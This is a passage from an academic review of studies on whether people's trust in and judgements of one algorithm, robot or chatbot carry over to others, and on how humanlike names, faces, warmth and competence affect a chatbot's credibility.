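A further experiment addressed this problem by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly higher than the 4.45 for a person. A similar message about people had no effect on expectations of the second person.

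This is the strongest evidence that perceived sameness causes a judgement to spread. But the message said it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, which comes close to telling people not to generalise, and some participants may simply have complied.

The experiments also have no condition in which people read about a success or an uneventful day. Longoni and colleagues therefore cannot show how much the first failure raised expectations of a second, only that expectations were higher for algorithms than for people. People may have doubted government algorithms from the start. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in several experiments, everyone read that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were wrong, whoever made them. A general dislike of algorithms also should not have disappeared when people learned that algorithms differ. Manoli and colleagues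 did include a neutral story for comparison, but they studied moral conduct rather than competence.

Human supervision also removed the gap. People expected errors about as often from a person who made the final decision with the second algorithm's help (4.30) as from a person working alone (4.60), and less often than from an algorithm working alone (5.39). Longoni and colleagues argue that people do not see a human and an algorithm working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that people expect the human to catch the mistakes.

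These experiments measured an outcome closer to credibility than the moral ratings are, because someone who expects an algorithm to miscalculate has a reason to doubt its answers. Three experiments also found that people were less willing to apply for a public service after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. In another experiment, with 200 people, an algorithm or a person had failed while monitoring child abuse for one police department. Participants then rated their trust in a second department at 2.52 out of 7 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both used a person (d = 1.13). But none of these experiments had a machine tell participants something they could believe or reject.

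### Meeting one robot and judging robots in general

Studies of contact with robots come closer to the Plymouth proposal, because they involve real machines and mostly pleasant encounters. They draw on the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 contact hypothesis, which holds that, under the right conditions, meeting members of another group reduces hostility towards the whole group.

Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021), in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, tested this with 40 pairs of people who knew each other well, mostly friends. In 20 of the pairs, one person spent up to five minutes in a pretend shop with the robot Pepper, which recommended shampoos, then recorded a video about it for their partner. In the other 20, one person had no contact with a robot and recorded a video about a human they had recently met.

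The researchers measured attitudes to robots in general with a questionnaire, scored from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative), and a version of the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. People who had met Pepper became more positive on both. Their questionnaire scores improved from 2.82 to 2.48, while scores in the group with no contact stayed almost the same (2.80 and 2.79). The improvement was 0.64 of the standard deviation of individual changes.

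The friends who only watched a video about Pepper did not change their questionnaire answers, but their scores on the implicit test improved, falling from 0.41 to 0.25. Sarda Gou and colleagues found a similar improvement in a second study with the robot Nao, and they conclude that hearing about a friend's encounter can change attitudes people are not aware of.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak because people may score closer to neutral the second time they take such a test. Scores also fell among friends who watched a video about a human, from 0.44 to 0.34. That change was not significant, but it was more than half as large as the change among those who heard about Pepper. In the second study, the comparison group took the implicit test only once, so the researchers could not tell how much repetition contributed.

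The questionnaire result for people who met Pepper does not have this problem, because everyone answered the questionnaire twice. It is reasonable evidence that a single meeting can improve attitudes to robots as a group, at least briefly. Each condition had 20 people, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the meeting. They did not test whether the change lasted or affected behaviour.

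A smaller pilot study, *My robot friend* (2022), tested more personal contact. Fifteen students and a robot took turns telling each other about themselves, while 13 other students had no interaction with a robot. Those who had talked to the robot felt more positive about robots and saw them as warmer and more similar to humans. The last finding suggests that one encounter can make the whole category seem more human. But the sample is tiny, and the study cannot separate the effect of sharing personal details from that of meeting any robot.

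Outside the laboratory, *Great Expectations?* (2019) found that people who had met real robots worried less about robots becoming dangerous. People who remembered more fictional robots they saw as bad expected more danger from real ones. Neither finding shows what caused what, because people who fear robots may avoid them and also remember the frightening films better.

### Whether the category includes a plain robot

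None of these studies varied how humanlike the first agent looked, so they cannot show that the effect of a humanlike appearance carries over to the rest of the category.

They also leave unclear which robots the category includes. A person who answers questions about "robots" just after meeting Pepper may be thinking of Pepper, or of machines like it. A better opinion of robots in general may not extend to a mechanical lifting arm. The Plymouth researchers avoided this ambiguity by having people respond to a particular plain robot in front of them.

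Robots may also be harder to lump together than software. People cannot see any difference between the algorithms used in Arkansas and Kentucky, and a short message about how algorithms vary was enough to remove the gap between algorithms and people. Seeing two very different robots might have the same effect without any message. However, Baxter's gain after NAO suggests that an impression can still spread between robots that look moderately different.

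Resemblance may sometimes matter more than category. Manoli and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Chernyak and Gary, in which children who had a pet dog treated a robot dog better than other children did. The children may have applied what they had learned from real dogs to the robot because it looked like a dog. If so, people's experience of humans might similarly benefit a humanoid robot but do little for a robot of another shape.

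The Plymouth proposal depends on a good impression spreading, but the larger studies tested only failure and harm. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test good deeds. Good impressions may spread less, because a competent conversation is less surprising and memorable than sabotage or a wrongful benefit cut. A care home that introduces its machines through a humanoid also risks making residents warier of all the others if the humanoid misbehaves in the first week.

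The contact studies are also hard to reconcile with one of the Plymouth results. People who began with Baxter gave way to NAO less often, though they should have been more receptive to it if any pleasant meeting with a robot improves people's view of robots. If that barely significant drop was real, meeting a plain robot must have changed something other than people's general attitude to robots, such as how much they expected the next one to behave like a person.

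## Chatbots, voices and on-screen faces

In the household experiments, it was hard to rule out that people trusted the humanoids more because the robots looked better equipped to fold a shirt. That explanation can't apply to a chatbot, which has no hands. If humanlike features make a chatbot more credible, it must be because they change how people regard it as a source.

Chatbots are also easier to study. Researchers can change a chatbot's name, tone or picture and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible when comparing two robots, and they can recruit thousands of people online. Experiments published since late 2025 show that humanlike cues often make a chatbot seem more human, but that their effect on trust and credibility is less consistent, depending on the cue, the task and the user.

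### What makes a chatbot seem human

In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) used answers from 373 people to distinguish three kinds of perceived humanlikeness in text-based agents. These are users' impressions, so they are closer to anthropomorphism than to humanlikeness as a property of the design.

| Kind of perceived humanlikeness | What the indirect measures cover |
|---|---|
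| Appearance | A general impression, and specific humanlike features |
| Capacity | The ability to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think |
| Personality | Competence, warmth and morality |

The researchers also used direct measures of each kind, and they recommend combining the two because they capture different judgements.

Personality measures overlap with credibility scales, as Godspeed's intelligence items do, so a study that measures humanlikeness by asking about personality will tend to find that humanlike chatbots are credible. Measures of capacity overlap less, because someone can believe that a chatbot makes choices without believing that it is honest.

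When users describe a chatbot in their own words, they mention more practical things. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on everyday topics such as food. Almost 68 per cent of participants rated the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike.

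The researchers then asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent of people mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 per cent whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5 per cent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, yet 75 per cent had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. Questionnaires may therefore prompt people to attribute qualities to a chatbot that they would not otherwise have considered. An AI model sorted the open answers and agreed only moderately with human coders, so the percentages for those answers are approximate.

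### Whether people trust a more humanlike chatbot

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design among 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Brazil, Japan, India and Egypt, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. Some people talked to a chatbot with a human name and emoji, an informal style and varying response times, while others talked to one with a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot either warm and empathetic or factual and focused on the task.

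The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale. To test whether people also trusted it more, the researchers had them play one round of an investment game like the one Zanatto used with NAO. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money. The chatbot received three times what the participant sent and chose how much to return.

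People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, the 95 per cent interval is about −0.11 to 0.12, so any average effect is well below the 0.32 that Roesler and colleagues found for people's behaviour towards humanlike robots. People did, however, send more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25).

This is strong evidence that humanlike design does not generally make people more willing to rely on a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about credibility. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. A person might believe its advice on cooking rice but not expect it to share money. However, the researchers also asked people directly about trust, including whether the chatbot's information was correct, and report no significant overall increase in trust on those questions either.

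The gain in perceived humanlikeness was also modest, about a third of a standard deviation, probably because every version used the same fluent model. A comparison with a clumsy, old-fashioned chatbot might produce a larger effect on trust, but it would also change how competent the chatbot seemed.

The average may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan the version with a human name and informal style but little warmth reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines, expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic.

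The evidence for these differences between countries is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. Each version also had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 or more. The researchers present the country results as exploratory.

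They attribute the overall result to the humanlike versions not seeming more intelligent or competent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested the effect of competence directly. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, the same three levels of competence. Each of 58 people talked to all nine versions and rated them on seven-point scales.

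The warmest versions of the chatbot scored 1.31 points higher for humanlikeness than the coldest, but only 0.60 points higher for trust. The most competent versions scored 2.31 points higher for trust than the least competent, but competence had no significant effect on humanlikeness. The chatbot's humanlikeness and people's trust in it therefore depended mostly on different traits.

Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's feelings. When it seemed to share those feelings, people found it more humanlike but did not trust it more.

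The size of these effects depends on how strongly the instructions changed the chatbot. Most of the gain from competence, 1.97 points, came between the minimal and medium levels, so people may mainly have been marking down a chatbot that gave poor answers. Warmth may matter more when two chatbots are equally capable, as they often are when a company chooses a design for its own product.

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) measured trust and credibility separately in two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions. Describing the chatbot in machinelike terms, as precise and objective, increased trust. This fits the machine heuristic, the basis for one of Finkel and Krämer's predictions.

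In the second experiment, 868 people asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and gave short, factual answers. Kai gave people a stronger sense of social presence, and people who felt more social presence evaluated the chatbot more favourably. The researchers call this an indirect gain across their main outcomes.

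An indirect gain does not necessarily mean that people found Kai more credible overall. Silva Luna and colleagues expected human cues to work through social presence and machine cues through the machine heuristic. These effects on credibility could cancel out if Kai seemed like better company but less exact.

The two experiments suggest that people want different things from a chatbot they read about and one they talk to. The experiments also differed in topic and in what people read beforehand, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

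### Faces and gender

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) tested whether giving a chatbot a human picture makes people more willing to accept humanlike talk from it. 193 Korean university students had a short counselling session with a scripted chatbot called Cure, which appeared as either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless robotic device.

The researchers also varied how much Cure disclosed about itself while discussing problems such as academic stress. One version gave only facts, another described a painful experience that someone else had told it about, and a third presented the experience as its own and described its negative feelings. The researchers measured trust with four questions about Cure's ability as a counsellor, so their measure is close to the competence part of credibility.

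Cure's appearance had no significant overall effect on trust, but the direction of the difference depended on what Cure said. When Cure gave only facts, trust was 4.12 out of 7 with the machine picture and 3.19 with the human one. Judging by the standard errors in the article, that gap is about three times its standard error. When Cure described its own painful feelings, trust was 3.60 with the machine picture and 4.26 with the human one. With the machine picture, average trust was highest, at 4.37, when Cure recounted someone else's experience, but not reliably higher than in the other two versions.

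Jang and colleagues suggest that people do not expect machines to have feelings, so a machine that describes deep emotion violates their expectations unless it has a human face. They found that people did not consider the emotional talk inappropriate, even from the faceless device.

Students rated the machine-looking Cure higher for anthropomorphism than the version with a human photograph, and found it more authentic (3.86 against 3.40). They may have seen a stock photograph beside scripted messages as a pretence. In Finkel and Krämer's video experiment with Pepper and Nao, a humanlike design also did not lead people to attribute more human qualities to the machine.

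The researchers removed 21 people from one of the six groups after a suspicious burst of responses. That group had seen the machine picture and heard about someone else's experience, so the removal could affect the peak in trust found in that group but not the comparisons between facts and deep emotion. The students chose their replies from prewritten messages, and a free conversation might have made either version of Cure more or less convincing.

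When Cure had a human picture, students found it more authentic if it described painful feelings of its own than if it gave only facts, although a scripted chatbot has no such experiences. Jang and colleagues warn that a human face may make such false claims more believable, which matters most in mental-health support.

An agent that looks like a celebrity can benefit from that person's reputation. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on customer-service agents that appeared on screen as digital people. People found agents that looked like celebrities more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, whether an AI or a human controlled them, although the resemblance did not change what the agents could do. People also reacted less negatively when these agents made mistakes.

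In an earlier conference paper, *Celebrity at Your Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues used a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman. Customers were more forgiving of errors by celebrity agents than of errors by other digital humans. Errors damaged trustworthiness equally whether an AI or a person was in control.

This is a form of generalisation, since people's opinion of an actor carries over to a machine that looks like him. It differs from the Plymouth proposal because the judgement passes from a person to a machine and depends on a close resemblance. The comparison was between famous and unfamiliar human faces, so it does not show that a human face is more credible than no face.

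Human cues can also bring stereotypes. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI Assistants* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026), people rated the competence, trustworthiness and goodwill of assistants that appeared female or male and did stereotypically feminine or masculine tasks. People did not prefer female assistants overall. They rated very feminine assistants most credible on feminine tasks and least credible on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task.

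The sharpest contrast is between assistants that people *perceived* as more or less feminine. The researchers could assign people to a female-looking assistant but couldn't control how feminine they found it, so people with stronger stereotypes may account for part of the pattern. Even so, the finding shows why adding human features is not a simple way to gain credibility, since a woman's face may make an assistant more credible for one job and less credible for another.

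Users often assign a gender to chatbots that have no explicit gender cues, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025), so leaving out the face and voice does not necessarily prevent this. They typically perceive ChatGPT as male, but can perceive it as female when its ability to give emotional support is emphasised.

### Following the same users over time

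Experiments like these last only minutes, while many people now use AI every day. Researchers often study regular users with a single survey, which can show that people who see an AI as humanlike also find it credible, but can't show why.

Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, with 618 people in the first and 485 in the fourth. They asked whether people saw AI as a tool or a social actor, and how credible they found it. Within each wave, enjoyment and perceived intelligence helped explain the link between seeing AI as a social actor and finding it credible, as did social presence in the first wave. These factors did not link credibility to whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI.

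The researchers then used a statistical model that separates each person's usual level from their changes over time. They tested whether people who saw AI as more of a social actor than was usual for them later felt more social presence or enjoyment than usual, and then found AI more credible than usual. The data did not support any such chain of changes within individuals.

Both results can be true if, for example, Anna rates AI 6 out of 7 for both social presence and credibility in every wave, and Ben rates it 2 for both. Each wave then shows a strong link between the two ratings. But neither person's ratings ever change, so there is no evidence that making AI feel more present to Ben would make him find it more credible. Anna may like new technology and rate it highly on everything.

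Researchers cannot distinguish this from a real effect with a single survey, because it records Anna and Ben only once. The same problem affects any study that measures social presence and credibility at the same time and then describes one as leading to the other. It also affects the indirect gains in the experiment with Kai, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot but could not assign how much social presence they felt.

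However, social presence may still affect credibility. The survey was part of a project that took six measurements within a year, according to Klein and Utz, so the waves were probably about two months apart. At that interval, the survey would not detect an effect that appears during a conversation and fades by the next day. Established users may also have changed their opinions too little for the model to detect much, and about a fifth of the original group had dropped out by the fourth wave.

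KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a study published in 2026 in which Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed using it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlikeness was not directly linked to perceived risk.

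Chen's explanation is that users can't easily judge what goes on inside the technology, so they rely on how comfortable they feel. His team also found that the link grew stronger at higher levels of comfort, which would mean a very pleasant assistant lowers people's guard more than a slightly pleasant one.

This is plausible, but a survey of this kind can't establish the effect described in the headline. People who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more for that reason, and those who worry a lot probably never bought one. An experiment that gave people the same assistant with either a flat or a natural voice could test Chen's explanation. It would still measure perceived safety rather than credibility, since someone who is relaxed about being recorded may not believe the assistant's answers.

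Even a sound measurement of trust may soon be out of date. Said (2026) followed 27 users of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Their trust changed as they adjusted their expectations, learned to phrase requests better and decided when to rely on the chatbot. Its humanlikeness influenced their trust, as did its perceived ability, privacy concerns and how far they trusted Snapchat itself. The study is small and qualitative, so it cannot show how much each factor mattered, but it suggests that trust in an AI agent can change after the first impression.

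### How the findings compare with robots

Appearance alone does little for trust, which is the clearest point of agreement with the robot research. Xu and colleagues found that appearance had the weakest average link with trust of any humanlike feature, and Cure's picture had no overall effect. For chatbots, competence matters more than appearance, just as reliability mattered more than friendly manners when Pepper made mistakes.

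Appearance and behaviour also seem to work together in both cases. At Plymouth, people deferred more to NAO when it turned its gaze to them, but the same gaze had no such effect with Baxter. Zanatto suggested that it may not fit a machinelike body. Cure's emotional talk likewise gained trust only with a human picture. The two results concern different behaviours and rest on fairly small groups, but both suggest that humanlike behaviour may not bring a plain robot the benefits it brings a humanoid.

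The results differ most in how people behaved. The Plymouth participants yielded more often to the humanlike robot than to the plain one when each was the first robot they met, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall difference in how many points people sent. A robot across the table may exert more social pressure than text on a screen. The chatbot experiment was also about 80 times as large, so the Plymouth study's small sample may have exaggerated the gap it found.

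None of these studies tested whether using a humanlike chatbot changes how much people believe a plain one. Kadambi and colleagues came closest, because each participant used warm and cold versions in turn, but their statistical models don't include the order as a variable. If the order varied between participants, the same data could show whether using a warm version first made people trust a cold one more, or less by comparison.

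A proper test would be much cheaper with chatbots than with robots. Participants could talk to either a humanlike or a plain chatbot, then take advice on prices from a different, plain chatbot. The experiment proposed earlier for robots needs about 1,230 people, roughly half the number that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited online.

Finding carry-over between chatbots would not settle whether it also happens between robots. Longoni and colleagues found that people see algorithms as very similar to one another, so an impression should pass more easily between two chatbots than between a humanoid and a lifting machine. For the same reason, if a study clearly found no carry-over between chatbots, the Plymouth proposal would be less likely, unless meeting a robot in person leaves a much stronger impression than a conversation on a screen.
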